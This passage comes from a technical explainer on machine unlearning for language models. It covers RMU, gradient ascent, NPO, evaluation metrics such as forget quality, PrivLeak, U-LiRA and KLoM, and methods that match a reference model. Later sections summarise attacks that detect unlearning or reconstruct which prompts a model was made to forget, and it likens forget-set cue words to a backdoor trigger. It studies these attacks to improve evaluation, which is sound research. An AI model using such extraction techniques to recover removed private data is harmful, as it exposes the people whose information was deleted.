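The first term is smallest when every token of the forget set produces the same activation, $c\,u$, where $u$ is a random direction that the developer draws once and $c$ sets the length of this target. The second term is a retain loss, which keeps the activations for other text close to what they were before unlearning, and $\alpha$ sets its strength.

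A model that had never read about Marroz would process her name much like any other unfamiliar Portuguese name. Its activations would still differ between a sentence about her birth and one about her third novel, because the other words differ, whereas RMU moves the activations for both sentences to the same arbitrary point.

RMU's random target directions tend to be similar. It draws each component of $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and then scales the vector to length 1, so no component is negative and two independent draws have a cosine similarity of about 0.75 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). An observer with the weights would therefore have a fair idea of where to look, even without knowing which $u$ the developer drew. A later variant, adaptive RMU, scales the target to the length of each text's original activation, but the direction is still random.

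### Missing targets

Georgiev and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the *missing targets* problem. The correct stopping point for each example is the reference model's value for that example, which the developer doesn't have.

Suppose the biography also says that Marroz wrote in Portuguese. The original model gives this answer a probability of 90% too, but the reference model would guess it from her name 85% of the time. In the simplified version of gradient ascent above, the probabilities of both answers fall at the same rate, so "Portuguese" reaches the reference model's value after four steps and "1931" after sixteen. If a developer stops after four steps, the model still answers "1931" 85% of the time. After sixteen, it almost never says that a novelist with a Portuguese-sounding name wrote in Portuguese, and at any point in between, both probabilities are wrong.

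Georgiev and colleagues observed this overshoot in image classifiers. They ran an unlearning method called SCRUB, which raises the error on the forget set while trying to maintain performance on other data, and compared its outputs for individual images with those of retrained models. Different images reached the retrained models' values at different times, and for many images in the forget set, further training then moved the outputs away from those values. Outputs for examples with low memorization scores should hardly change. Their own method, datamodel matching, estimates the retrained models' outputs and trains towards them.

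Unlearning can even leave a model further from the reference than it was at the start. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) shows this for logistic regression, a simple classifier, and attributes it to statistical dependence between the forget set and the retain set. If the forget set is a random sample of the training data, a model retrained without it should do about as well on it as on any other unseen data. A method that pushes performance on the forget set below that level must also damage performance on unseen data in general.

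Some methods do not usually overshoot. Developers normally add a retain loss to gradient ascent or NPO, and this can stop the unlearning too early. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen methods, all milder than plain gradient ascent, on Llama models of three sizes, using TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors. They measured the gap between the log probability of the correct token and that of its strongest competitor at the position in each answer where the model was most uncertain. In 41 of the 42 combinations of method and size, the average gap stayed above the retrained model's, so the models still favoured the correct token too much. The one exception had lost much of its general ability. When Yin and colleagues ran plain gradient ascent, the gap kept falling without limit and general performance collapsed within tens of steps.

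One explanation is that once the gradient from the forget loss has faded, as it does in NPO, the retain loss keeps the model where it is. Where the two losses balance depends on the strength of the retain loss and how much the forget and retain datasets overlap, not on the reference value, so undershooting and overshooting have the same cause.

Yin and colleagues then tried to push the models further by adding a loss whose targets are the retrained model's gaps. The loss penalises gaps above the target but not gaps below it. On the smallest Llama model, the average gap ended about 31 units below the retrained model's, which is a very large overshoot on a logarithmic scale.

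They also measured how well membership inference attacks could separate the forget set from other text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. For SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, the average score fell from 0.89 to 0.13. A score that far below chance means the attacks could still separate the two, but because the forget set looked unusually unfamiliar. Across the fourteen methods, the average distance from chance barely changed, from 0.33 to 0.32. Knowing the target therefore helps only if the loss also corrects a model that overshoots it.

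### Gibberish and paraphrases

The most obvious sign of overshooting is text that no ordinary model would write. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to make a 1-billion-parameter Llama model unlearn a tenth of the authors in the TOFU dataset. When asked about the professions of one author's parents, the model repeated "always" over and over. This reply got a perfect score on the standard forgetting metrics because it had no overlap with the true answer.

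This kind of collapse happens partly because gradient ascent penalises every token in an answer. In the sentence "Marroz was born in 1931", only the year is private, but the method also pushes down the probability of "was", "born" and "in". This push is small at first for words the model predicts confidently, and it grows as they become less probable. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) examined collapsed models by deleting one prompt token at a time and measuring how much the probability of the output changed. The models no longer responded to any part of the prompt and produced the same kind of nonsense whatever the question. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the indiscriminate penalty on common words.

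A model usually stays fluent after NPO, but its answers can still contain the fact. Probabilities must add up to 1, so when the target answer becomes less likely, other answers become more likely. The derivatives above show that each competing logit rises in proportion to its token's current probability, so the likeliest alternatives tend to gain most. In a model that knows Marroz's birth year, many of those alternatives are other ways of stating it. Li and colleagues call this the *squeezing effect*.

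In one test, many answers were sampled from the original model, sorted by probability and rated by another language model for closeness in meaning to the true answer. The most probable answers were also the closest in meaning. During unlearning, gradient ascent and NPO both made these close alternatives more probable at first. Gradient ascent later destroyed them along with everything else, while under NPO they stayed probable.

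One example concerns a fictitious author who "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". After NPO, the probability of that sentence had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model still answered, "She mainly writes in English." This proves little by itself, because a model never trained on the author might well guess English. Stronger evidence is that NPO's answers were considerably closer in meaning to the originals than the answers of retrained models were. A model can therefore overshoot on the exact wording, making it less probable than a retrained model would, while forgetting too little of the fact itself.

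Li and colleagues address this by lowering the probability of the model's own most confident answers as well as the listed one. This reduced the paraphrasing, but the method still sets no reference value at which to stop. If the model's confident answers include reasonable guesses that the reference model would also make, the method suppresses those too.

### Forget-set wording as a cue

Suppose somebody asks which of four writers won the 1998 Nobel Prize in Literature, and Delfina Marroz is one of the wrong options. The reference model would not recognize her name and would choose José Saramago. An unlearned model may answer incorrectly only because her name is in the prompt.

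In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter model that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity. They took questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and replaced one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the forget set. Compared with the original model, accuracy fell by 19% after unlearning with RMU, and by 28% or 51% after unlearning with NPO, depending on the retain loss.

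Dang and colleagues compare the effect to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model by tampering with its training data. RMU repeatedly pairs forget-set words with a meaningless activation, so the model learns to produce that activation whenever the words appear. Gradient ascent and NPO teach a similar association because they raise the model's error on forget-set text. The retain set could counteract this only if it contained the same words in harmless contexts, which it often doesn't.

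The model's internal activity gives further evidence that it still recognises the material. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning methods, describes an experiment with three groups of questions about fictitious authors: the forget set, the retain set and questions the model had never seen. All three came from the same source and had similar internal representations before unlearning. Afterwards, the never-seen questions stayed close to the retain set, while the forget set formed a distant cluster. The separation tended to be clearer when forgetting was more effective. If the model had never seen the forget set, those questions would have stayed with the other unseen ones.

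When the experimenters put a forget-set question and an ordinary question in the same prompt, the representation of the whole prompt moved towards the distant cluster and the model answered the ordinary question less well. An observer who sees only text could use this to test for unlearning without a classifier, by asking the same harmless questions with and without a suspected name and checking whether the name makes the answers worse.

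## Testing whether an unlearned model can be told apart

Gibberish, or a sudden weakness around one name, reveals that a model was badly unlearned. A model with neither flaw can still differ from the reference model, so researchers have built tests that measure the difference. The result depends on which models a test compares, which outputs it uses and how it combines them into one score. Every common test gives a good score to some kind of badly unlearned model.

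### Forget quality

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark of fictitious authors used in several of the experiments above. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. A developer fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs and then tries to make it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Since these authors appear nowhere else, the developer can make a reference model with little compute by fine-tuning a fresh copy of the base model on only the remaining authors.

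The benchmark's measure of forgetting starts with a *truth ratio* for each question $q$ in the forget set:

$$R(q) = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat{a}_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}_i|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}.$$

Here $\tilde{a}$ is a paraphrase of the correct answer, the five $\hat{a}_i$ are wrong answers in the same style, and the exponents turn each answer's probability into an average per token, so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data. If a model gives "Marroz's birth year was 1931" an average probability of 0.9 per token and the versions with wrong years 0.5, the ratio is about 0.56. For a model that doesn't know the birth year, it should be close to 1.

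A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the ratios from the unlearned model with those from the reference model. Let $F_U(r)$ be the fraction of the unlearned model's ratios that are no larger than $r$, and $F_R(r)$ the same fraction for the reference model. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

$$D = \sup_r \left|F_U(r) - F_R(r)\right|.$$

*Forget quality* is the p-value of this test, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A high value counts as success. As a check, Maini and colleagues compared models from two families trained on the same authors and got a p-value of 0.90. When they compared a model trained on all the authors with one trained without the forget set, the p-value was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. None of their four unlearning methods reached 0.05 when the forget set was two authors. Some reached it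 with larger forget sets, but those models had become unusable.

A high p-value means only that the test did not find a difference, which is more likely when there are few questions. With two authors and 40 questions, the gap must exceed about 0.30 for the p-value to fall below 0.05. With twenty authors and 400 questions, a gap of about 0.10 is enough. The test can therefore miss a flaw on a small forget set that it would detect on a large one.

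The test also pools the ratios from all the questions, so it can miss differences on individual questions. Suppose the reference model, which never saw the data, has a ratio of 0.5 on one question and 1.5 on another, and the unlearned model has 1.5 on the first and 0.5 on the second. The unlearned model differs from the reference on both questions, but the two sets of ratios are identical, so the gap is zero.

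A third weakness is that the score depends on how the answers are worded. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model unlearn two of the authors. The base-10 logarithm of its forget quality rose from −20.73 to −5.03, which is still a failure but would look like great progress to anyone ranking methods by score. Yet the model still answered questions about the removed authors word for word as before. When Cho and colleagues recomputed the score using the original answers instead of paraphrases, it was −31.05.

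The name "forget quality" can mislead because papers define it differently. *SOUL* (2024) uses it for one minus the p-value and counts a larger divergence between the forget and retain sets as success. A score of 0.95 under that definition is not comparable to 0.95 under the original one.

### Privacy leakage

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) made 7-billion-parameter models unlearn BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books and tested them in six ways. One is a membership inference test, which measures whether the model treats forget-set passages differently from similar passages it never saw (the hold-out set).

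The test first scores how familiar each passage is to the model, using only the passage's least probable tokens, because text that a model has trained on tends to contain few surprises for it. It then computes the AUC, which can be read as the chance that a random forget-set passage looks less familiar than a random held-out one. (Yin and colleagues' scores, quoted earlier, run the other way.) Finally it compares this with the AUC of a retrained model:

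$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

Suppose the retrained model's AUC is 0.5. A model that still knows the forget set well might have an AUC of 0.05, for a score of −0.9. A model that has overshot might have an AUC of 0.95, for a score of +0.9. The target is zero, so the score penalises overshooting as heavily as undershooting, unlike a test of whether the model can still recite the text.

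The comparison with a retrained model matters because the held-out passages may differ from the forget set in topic or date. If they do, even a model trained on neither set will assign higher probability to one of them, so an AUC of exactly 0.5 would itself be evidence of unlearning. Only one of the eight methods that Lee and colleagues tried avoided severe leakage.

Like forget quality, though, the score is an average over passages. Suppose unlearning leaves half of the forget set more familiar than any held-out passage and the other half less familiar than any of them. The AUC is then 0.5 and the leakage is zero, although an observer could pick out every forget-set passage by looking for unusually high or low familiarity. A model so badly damaged that all text is equally unfamiliar to it would also get an AUC of 0.5.

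### Testing one example at a time

Judging each example against what is normal for that example fixes the problem with pooling. The reference values are 2% for "1931" and 85% for "Portuguese", so an unlearned model that gives each answer a probability of 20% is suspiciously high on the first and suspiciously low on the second, and no single threshold catches both.

*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) introduced a test of this kind called U-LiRA, which adapts the likelihood ratio attack from membership inference research. Georgiev and colleagues describe it roughly as follows.

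1. Set aside some validation examples, train many models on different samples of the remaining data, and run the unlearning method on every one of them.
2. Pick an example at random, with equal chances of a forget-set example and a validation example, and record an unlearned model's output on it.
3. Let an adversary see the output and guess which kind of example it was.

The best possible guess compares how probable the output is under each of the two explanations, and the adversary uses the many models to estimate those probabilities. If the unlearning method worked, the adversary should be right about half the time. Across all the unlearning methods in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, U-LiRA was far more accurate than a simpler attack without a separate rule for each example. Both attacks ranked the methods in much the same order, so the simpler attack was useful for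 comparing methods but underestimated how much they leaked. Looking at single examples also shows whether a method raises the risk for a few people while lowering it on average. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) adapts the test to language models and reports that it still detects unlearned texts with high confidence.

U-LiRA does not detect when an unlearning method ruins the model. Both of the adversary's explanations concern models that have been through unlearning, so a method that destroys every model it is applied to gets a perfect result. If the model's output is random, it is equally random on forget-set and validation examples, and the adversary can do no better than chance.

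Georgiev and colleagues' comparison between groups of unlearned and retrained models, mentioned earlier, closes this gap. They call it the *KL divergence of margins* (KLoM), where a margin is a number for how strongly a model prefers the correct answer to the alternatives. Write $f_x(U)$ and $f_x(R)$ for the margins of the unlearned and the reference models on an example $x$, as distributed over random seeds. Then

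$$\text{KLoM}(x) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_x(R) \,\|\, f_x(U)\big).$$

For example, suppose the test uses the question of where Marroz was born, and the probability of "Lisbon" in place of the margin. A tester trains 100 reference models without the biography. She also trains 100 models with it and applies an unlearning method to each. Then she sorts all the models by the probability they give to "Lisbon".

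| | Below 10% | 10–30% | Above 30% | KLoM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference models | 20 | 60 | 20 | – |
| Careful unlearning | 10 | 60 | 30 | 0.06 |
| Random output | 98 | 1 | 1 | 2.74 |

For the careful method the calculation is

$$0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} + 0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.6} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.3} \approx 0.06.$$

A model with random output gives every token about the same tiny probability, so all 100 such models belong in the lowest group. The divergence would then be infinite, because reference models do turn up in groups where no unlearned model does. The table moves one model into each empty group to keep the number finite:

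$$0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.98} + 0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.01} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.01} \approx 2.74.$$

These models would pass U-LiRA, since they also give "Lisbon" next to no probability for a Lisbon-born novelist in the validation set. They fail KLoM because, unlike the reference models, they don't make reasonable guesses.

A second batch of 100 reference models would not split exactly 20–60–20, and with groups of this size, chance alone produces an average divergence of about 0.02. The careful method's score of 0.06 could therefore reflect a slight imperfection in the method or just chance. Without comparing two batches of reference models, we can't tell what a good score is.

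KLoM can also miss inconsistencies across a model's answers because it checks one example at a time. Suppose half of the reference models consistently treat Marroz as Portuguese and half as Brazilian. Each unlearned model might instead choose between the two at random for each question, saying for example that she was born in Lisbon but went to school as a child in Recife. The proportions of answers to each question could still match those of the reference models, and every KLoM score could be zero. An observer who asked one model both questions might notice the mismatch.

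Georgiev and colleagues point out that the reference distribution is partly a matter of choice, because an unlearned model could safely resemble any set of useful models that never trained on the forget set. Using models from a different training procedure could reduce the computation the test needs, but a difference might then come from the procedure and not from the unlearning. Computation is the main obstacle for language models. Maini and colleagues considered such a per-example test for TOFU but rejected it because the guidelines they had in mind called for more than 500 copies of the model. Georgiev and colleagues applied KLoM to image classifiers, which are small enough to train many times.

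### Detecting unlearning from unrelated prompts

All of these tests use the forget set, but an outside observer usually doesn't know what the developer removed and may have only a model and some ordinary questions. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen and colleagues tested whether such an observer could still detect unlearning.

Chen and colleagues took four chat models with 7 to 34 billion parameters and used an unlearning method, RMU or NPO, to remove the hazardous knowledge covered by WMDP, a set of questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They gave the original and unlearned versions of each model the same prompts and trained a small neural network to tell which version had produced a given response. The network received only the text of the response in one setup and the model's pre-logit activations in the other. These activations are the last numbers the model computes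 before its scores for the next token. Somebody with the weights can read them, but an ordinary user can't.

Chen and colleagues report over 90% accuracy on unrelated prompts, where guessing would give 50%, but this does not hold for every combination of model, method and access. After NPO, text alone was enough to identify an unlearned model, and accuracy for the smallest model was 99–100% in every setting. This is probably because NPO had made the model's answers worse in general. RMU leaves subtler traces. The table shows the network's accuracy on general-knowledge questions from MMLU when it was given only text.

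| Model | Parameters | Accuracy after RMU, text only |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 7 billion | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 77% |
| Yi | 34 billion | 96% |

When activations were used instead of text, accuracy after RMU was generally above 90% for all four models, including the one whose text revealed almost nothing. NPO shifts the final layer's activations along their main direction of variation. RMU causes no such simple shift in the final layer, but it does in earlier layers, around the ones it changed. The final-layer activations still differ after RMU, but in a more complicated way that a network can detect.

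Chen and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that unlearning is easier to detect in larger models. The four models come from four different families, unlearning was slightly harder to detect in the 14-billion-parameter model than in the 8-billion-parameter one, and the trend depends mostly on the smallest and largest models.

The Llama network's accuracy depended on its training prompts. When Chen and colleagues trained it on an even mix of prompts about the removed knowledge and general prompts, it was right 79% of the time on MMLU and 68% on everyday chat prompts. When they trained it only on prompts about the removed knowledge, it was right 95% of the time on further prompts of that kind but 52% on MMLU. It had presumably learned to recognise the incoherent replies that RMU produces on hazardous topics, which would not help on other topics. The experiment also assumes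 a well-equipped observer, with plenty of labelled responses from both an original model and an unlearned one.

### The missing comparison

If a network can tell the unlearned model from the original, unlearning has changed the model, as it is supposed to. A reference model that never saw the hazardous material would also differ from the original, so this comparison doesn't show whether the unlearned model differs from the reference model.

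The network might have detected any of at least three things: a trace of unlearning itself, a side effect of fine-tuning that further training on any topic might have left, or the legitimate effect of not having the knowledge. The last is less plausible for questions about, say, clustering algorithms. Chen and colleagues found that networks trained to detect RMU in one model often worked on the others, which suggests a common mark rather than the quirks of one pair of models. But the network trained on Llama did poorly on other models, and a common mark could still come from fine-tuning.

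Comparing unlearned models with models trained without the removed content, on prompts unrelated to that content, would settle whether the two can be told apart. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for language models using a trained detector. Chen and colleagues' models would be hard to test this way, because only the companies that made them can retrain them without the relevant material.

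Cho and colleagues come closest. Their measure, FADE, compares complete answers where KLoM compares a single number:

$$\text{FADE} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_R \,\|\, p_U) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_U \,\|\, p_R),$$

where $p_R$ and $p_U$ are the probabilities that the reference model and the unlearned model give to whole answers to a question. They estimate it by sampling 100 answers per question from each model and computing how probable both models find them. A model that has lost a reasonable guess does badly on the first term, and a model that writes gibberish does badly on the second. They also measured how large the score is when the only difference between two models is the randomness of training.

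Cho and colleagues applied five unlearning methods on TOFU, with three random seeds each. Many of the unlearned models ended up further from the reference than the original model was, even though their forget quality improved. This is good evidence that unlearned models differ from never-trained ones by more than a change of seed would explain. But it applies to an observer who knows which questions to ask and can read the model's probabilities, and doesn't establish whether someone chatting about another topic would notice a difference.

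They made the same comparison for image generators, where the difference is visible. When asked for Van Gogh's style, models that had never trained on it consistently produced a lot of brown and blue and wavy backgrounds, whatever the seed. Models unlearned with two other methods scored 98% and 100% on the benchmark's test, which only checks that a classifier no longer recognises a Van Gogh, but the images from these models had no consistent style or hardly any style. In *Unlearning Isn’t Forgetting*, image classifiers that had unlearned a whole class of objects also passed standard tests, but comparing them with retrained models revealed traces of that class.

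### Identifying what was removed

Knowing what a model has unlearned is more useful to an attacker than knowing only that it has unlearned something. Deepak and colleagues built their 258 models to study the problem of identifying what a model had unlearned, and *FUMA*, by Mou, Deepak and colleagues, gives the detailed results. In the main experiments, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model had unlearned one question and its answer. The observer had to pick the removed question out of five, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The table gives the results over 101 models.

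| What the observer has | Correct first choice |
|---|---|
| Replies, which GPT-4 judged | 23% |
| Token probabilities | 20–23% |
| Token probabilities from both the unlearned and the original model | 49% |
| The unlearned model's weights | 99% |

An observer with the weights of these models could nearly always identify the unlearned question, and was still right 98% of the time when choosing among 1,000 candidates. Observers who had neither the weights nor the original model could learn practically nothing. The same questions had not stood out on a related measurement before unlearning, so the signal came from the unlearning and not from something unusual about the questions.

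The 99% depends on how Mou and colleagues did the unlearning. They left the original weights alone and trained a small *adapter*, a set of additional weights that the observer could examine separately. When they used only the original weights, the figure was 33%, which is still above chance. This suggests that a developer who changes all the weights (full fine-tuning), or blends the adapter into them before release, would be less exposed to the attack. The attack experiments used one unlearning method and did not test full fine-tuning.

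The near-chance results from text do not necessarily conflict with Chen and colleagues' detector, because the two experiments differ in what was removed and what had to be detected. Removing a single fact leaves much less to notice than removing whole fields of hazardous knowledge, and an observer can recognise that a model has changed without being able to tell which of five facts is gone.

When an unlearned model refuses to answer, its replies alone can be enough to tell it apart. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, studied three unlearning methods that tend to make a model decline questions about the removed content. They tested the methods on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using three benchmarks. Using only the models' replies and a collection of prompts known not to have been removed, they identified the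 people or things the models had unlearned with 100% accuracy and reconstructed up to 95% of the removed prompts. Earlier attacks had assumed that the attacker already knew the prompt and wanted the answer.

The prompts a model was trained to forget can themselves be sensitive. For example, Au and colleagues describe a medical assistant that declines to discuss one patient in connection with HIV treatment. It never states a diagnosis, but the refusal suggests one because the assistant answers other questions about the same patient normally. A model that never saw the patient's records would not be expected to treat that one combination differently. The usual scores on the forget set did not predict how easily the prompts could be recovered, so a developer who checks only whether the answers are gone would miss this leak.

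The method relies on the attacker knowing roughly what the removed prompts look like. In the benchmarks, the removed questions follow the same patterns as the retained ones and concern people or companies that also appear in the retained data, but real deletion requests may follow less regular patterns.

### What a fair test needs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new unlearning method leaves traces, and tests it on a benchmark like TOFU, where reference models take little compute to train. Comparing one unlearned model with one reference model would not be enough, even with 10,000 replies, because a good detector could probably separate two reference models trained with different seeds. The sample size for this test is the number of models, which here is two.

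The detector should therefore be trained on several models of each kind and tested on models it has never seen. Even a few test models help, because a score would rank three new unlearned models above three new reference models by chance only 1 time in 20. With five of each, the probability is 1 in 252. The same models can be used to check the detector. If it works properly, it will find no difference between two groups of reference models, but it will tell reference models from originals on questions about the removed authors. A detector that can't tell those apart provides very little evidence when it finds no traces in the unlearned models.

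Another control is a model given harmless further training, such as fine-tuning on cookery recipes for about as many steps as the unlearning took. If this training starts from the original model, the control tests whether a detector like Chen and colleagues' responds to unlearning specifically or to any fine-tuning. If it starts from a reference model, the control was never trained on the removed authors but has had a similar amount of extra training. If unlearned models differ from plain reference models but not from these fine-tuned ones, the strict definition is still violated. However, the observer has learned only that somebody fine-tuned the model, which reveals little because developers fine-tune almost every model they release.

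The developer should also state with the result whether the observer saw text, probabilities or weights, whether it had the original model for comparison, and whether it could choose its own prompts or knew a list of candidates. An observer with the weights can also, for example, train the model a little more and time how fast the knowledge returns, as Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues did with image classifiers. Mou and colleagues' models would pass as almost untraceable in a test that used only replies but fail almost completely in one that used the weights.

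## Matching the outputs of a reference model

A developer with a reference model can also use it as a target during unlearning. They train the original model to give the same outputs as the reference model, instead of pushing it away from the forget set and checking the result afterwards. Georgiev and colleagues call this *oracle matching*. Each round of training adjusts the original model's weights to bring its outputs closer to the reference model's on the forget set and a random sample of the retain set.

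For a language model, the natural loss is the KL divergence

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OM}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_R(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right],$$

where $\pi_R$ gives the reference model's probabilities for the next token. (Georgiev and colleagues worked with image classifiers and minimised the squared difference between the two models' logits, which is also smallest when the models agree.) Write $q_v$ for the reference model's probability of token $v$ and $p_v$ for the current model's. Differentiating gives

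$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{OM}}}{\partial z_v} = p_v - q_v.$$

Each step lowers a token's logit if the model gives the token a higher probability than the reference model does, and raises it if the probability is lower. The table compares this method with gradient ascent for Marroz's birth year, where the reference value is 0.02.

| Probability of "1931" | Gradient ascent | Oracle matching |
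|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 down | 0.88 down |
| 0.5 | 0.50 down | 0.48 down |
| 0.02 | 0.98 down | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 down | 0.019 up |

The same training run can lower the probability of "1931" from 90% to 2% and that of "Portuguese" from 90% to only 85%, because each answer has its own target probability. The other plausible birth years also have targets, so the model learns to guess among them. Yin and colleagues' loss also used targets from a retrained model, but it lacked the upward push in the last row of the table, so their models overshot the targets.

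For ridge regression, Georgiev and colleagues worked out the whole path. If $\theta_*$ are the reference model's weights, $X$ holds the inputs of the full dataset and $\eta$ is the step size, then after $t$ steps

$$\theta_t - \theta_* = (I - 2\eta X^\top X)^t\,(\theta_0 - \theta_*).$$

Differences grew in Yu and colleagues' theorem about gradient ascent because a similar expression there has a plus sign, but here they shrink if the steps are small enough. If each step multiplies the difference by 0.9, a prediction that starts 0.02 away from the reference model's is about 0.0001 away after fifty steps.

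The examples used for matching have to include the forget set. In a simulation with 100 data points, 400 weights and five points to forget, matching the reference model only on the retained points made almost no progress. Nearly all of the necessary change was outside the span of the retained inputs, so the model could match the reference on every retained point and still keep what it learned from the other five.

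Georgiev and colleagues tested oracle matching on image classifiers, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and Living-17, a 17-class subset of ImageNet. As measured by KLoM, the matched models came close to retrained ones with less than 5% of the computation of full retraining, not counting the computation for the reference model. Retraining from scratch and stopping early took more than 60% of the computation of full retraining to do as well on the forget set. Outputs on individual examples rarely overshot their targets, so the exact stopping point mattered little. Matching on a sample of about 4% of the training data was enough for the model to agree with the reference on most retained images outside the sample.

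Oracle matching is circular as an unlearning method, because it requires training the reference model first, and a developer who has that model can simply release it. It is still useful as an experiment to test whether brief fine-tuning can reproduce the reference model's outputs at all.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, ran this experiment on language models. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a reference model on the English alone. When they trained the first model to match the second on both languages, the KL divergence between their outputs fell almost to zero. The same happened with models that had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Small language models can therefore closely match a reference model's outputs, but the matched models relearned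 the removed skills much faster than the reference models learned them.

### Predicting what retraining would give

Oracle matching needs only the reference model's outputs on a limited set of inputs, not its weights. If a developer could predict those outputs without training the reference model, the method would no longer be circular. Georgiev and colleagues' four-step method, datamodel matching, predicts them using *data attribution*, the study of how individual training examples affect a model's outputs.

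1. Train many models, each on a random subset of the training data, and record their outputs on each input of interest.
2. For each input $x$, fit a linear formula that predicts the output from the list of examples in the subset. The formula has a constant $\beta_0(x)$ and a coefficient $\beta_i(x)$ for every training example $i$, and adds up the coefficients of the examples present. A penalty on large coefficients sets most of them to zero, since most examples have little effect on any given output.
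3. Take the original model's output and subtract the coefficients of the forget set:

$$h(x) = f_x(\theta) - \sum_{i \in D_f} \beta_i(x).$$

4. Fine-tune the original model on the forget set and a sample of the retain set, as in oracle matching, with $h(x)$ in place of the reference model's output.

Suppose there are three documents about Marroz: the biography, an encyclopedia entry and a collection of reviews. The developer trains four models on different subsets of these documents, keeping the rest of the training data the same. We want to compare the models' log-odds for "Lisbon" as her birthplace.

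| Documents about Marroz in the training data | Log-odds of "Lisbon" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Biography | 0.6 | 65% |
| Encyclopedia entry | −0.4 | 40% |
| Biography and encyclopedia entry | 1.6 | 83% |
| Biography and reviews | 1.2 | 77% |

Subtracting the first row from the third gives the encyclopedia entry a coefficient of 1.0, and subtracting it from the fourth gives the reviews 0.6. The second row then gives a constant of −1.4, and the first gives the biography a coefficient of 2.0. The original model, trained on all three documents, has log-odds of 2.2, or a probability of 90%. To unlearn the biography, the developer subtracts 2.0 and gets a target of 0.2, or 55%. None of the four models was trained on just the encyclopedia entry and the reviews, but the formula predicts the output of such a model. The same coefficients work for other requests, such as removing the encyclopedia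 entry as well, which gives −0.8, or 31%.

The formula assumes that the documents' effects add up, which is wrong when documents repeat the same information. For example, if either the biography or the encyclopedia entry is enough to teach the birthplace, the log-odds might be 2 with one or both of them and −1 with neither. A linear fit over all four combinations then gives each document a coefficient of 1.5. If the developer removes only the biography, the formula's target is 0.5, a probability of 62%, but a model retrained without it would still have log-odds of 2, or 88%. If the developer removes both documents, the target is −1, which is correct. Partial overlap between documents is common, even though model builders often remove duplicates from training data.

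In Georgiev and colleagues' image experiments, the linear predictions were close to the retrained models' real outputs. The coefficients between different examples mattered when the forget set consisted of similar images, such as dogs facing the same way, because similar examples reinforce one another. Using only memorization scores, which measure each example's effect on itself, made the predictions much worse for these sets but did not make them worse for random ones.

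In 2024, datamodel matching scored close to full retraining on KLoM for both image collections. It also beat the gradient-based methods of the time, which often scored worse than the unmodified original model. It was least accurate on a minority of the retained images. Georgiev and colleagues suspect this was because the extra fine-tuning undid some of the original model's overfitting to those images.

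Although the fine-tuning took little computation, estimating the coefficients took a lot. For the main results, Georgiev and colleagues trained 20,000 models on random halves of the data, though they found that 1,000 were enough for effective unlearning. They leave this computation out of the comparison with retraining because one set of coefficients can serve many deletion requests. If training on half the data takes half the computation, training 1,000 such models takes as much as 500 full retrainings, so the method saves computation only after about 500 requests. Georgiev and colleagues also warn that the coefficients may need recalculating after many updates. TRAK, a faster way of estimating the coefficients, used about a thousandth of the computation and gave worse results, though they still beat those of the earlier methods. Georgiev and colleagues say that even the most efficient attribution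 methods take at least about as much computation as training the original model.

The problem is much larger for language models because each output would need its own coefficients. A CIFAR-10 classifier has ten outputs per image, whereas a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a million for a twenty-token answer. Georgiev and colleagues left language models for future work.

More recent methods apply data attribution to language model unlearning. *RapidUn* (2025) estimates how training examples influence each other and uses the estimates to weight each example in the unlearning updates. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for responses that a classifier doesn't attribute to the owners of the forget set. Neither method predicts what a retrained model would output, and nobody appears to have published datamodel matching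 for a language model.

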